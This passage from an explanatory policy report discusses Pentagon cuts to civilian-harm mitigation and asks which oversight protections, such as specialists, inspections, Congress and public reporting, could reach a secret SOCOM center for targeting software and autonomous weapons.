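The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an international organization that works with armed forces and victims, focuses on getting the Pentagon to carry out its existing policy. CIVIC's *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (2024) covers the Pentagon's progress before the cuts. After the inspectors' report, Hunke asked Congress to give the program enough money and to conduct "rigorous oversight" of how the Pentagon used it. Hunke also wanted a fully staffed Center of Excellence.

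CIVIC's approach would probably save more lives in the next few years than a treaty. It would apply to every strike, including one like the Minab strike, where people chose the target and an ordinary missile hit it. Congress could also act without waiting for Russia to agree. But one defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed office, so besides money, the specialists would need a guaranteed right to see targets and object to them.

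Ten Democratic lawmakers, including Rep. Jason Crow and Sen. Elizabeth Warren, made a similar appeal in a July letter. They called the cuts a failure of leadership that endangered American troops, ProPublica reported. The letter relied heavily on the inspectors' findings, including the loss of staff at the Center of Excellence. Crow had already questioned SOCOM's commander about lethal drones, so he would be well placed to ask what protections the new center will have.

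Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat has left victims without access to amends, such as payments or an official acknowledgment. Acknowledgment also helps the military, because officers can't learn from mistakes that their command never admits.

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, objected to Hegseth's idea of testing new autonomous weapons in combat (Turse, 2026, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*). Combat testing can reveal faults that a test range misses, such as a drone malfunctioning under jamming, but it puts people living nearby at risk from those faults. Gallego wants the Pentagon to keep requiring that weapons stay within a set area and that operators can stop them.

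### Which protections could reach a secret center

Secrecy would not exempt SOCOM's center from the policy on civilian harm. The 2018 law covers casualties from American military operations in general, so a death in a secret JSOC raid should count as much as one in an announced airstrike. Secrecy mostly affects who can check:

| Protection | Would it work for a secret center? |
|---|---|
| Civilian harm specialists and red teams | Yes, if they have clearances and can see the targets |
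| Independent inspections | Yes, though the public might see only a summary |
| Questions from Congress | Yes, in closed hearings and classified reports |
| A public channel for reporting harm | Partly, because victims may not know who attacked them |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Only if the United States joined, and probably not for targeting software |

Specialists inside the command are the most useful of these, because they can prevent deaths as well as record them. JSOC has already developed its own training on cognitive biases, such as noticing only the evidence that fits a first impression, and made it part of mission rehearsals and deployment preparation. SOCOM's center could add exercises in which the software gives wrong answers with high stated confidence. These would cost little and reveal nothing about real missions.

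But Colby's plan may not provide these specialists, because it would rebuild the teams at regional commands, and SOCOM is not one. A regional team could review a special operations strike in its area, but it would not necessarily see how SOCOM's center had trained or tested the software behind it. Someone at the center would need to review that training and testing before the software reached the regional commands.

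Inspections can also work where operations are secret. For the 2026 report, the DoD Inspector General sent people to JSOC's headquarters at Fort Bragg. In 2021, the same office found that SOCOM's procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations of the laws of war did not match Pentagon policy, which is a reason to examine the new center early. But even the Inspector General does not get full access. Policy officials refused to let the inspectors observe a meeting of the program's senior committee or use its tracking tool.

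The public channel is the hardest protection to make work. If a drone destroys a family's house, the family may not know whether the CIA, JSOC or another country sent it, and the United States may never acknowledge the attack. They would need one address for the whole Pentagon where they could file a report with only the place, the date and the names of the dead. An official with access to JSOC's records would then have to search both secret and public strikes. The abandoned database could have made that search easier if the Pentagon had finished it and included JSOC's missions.
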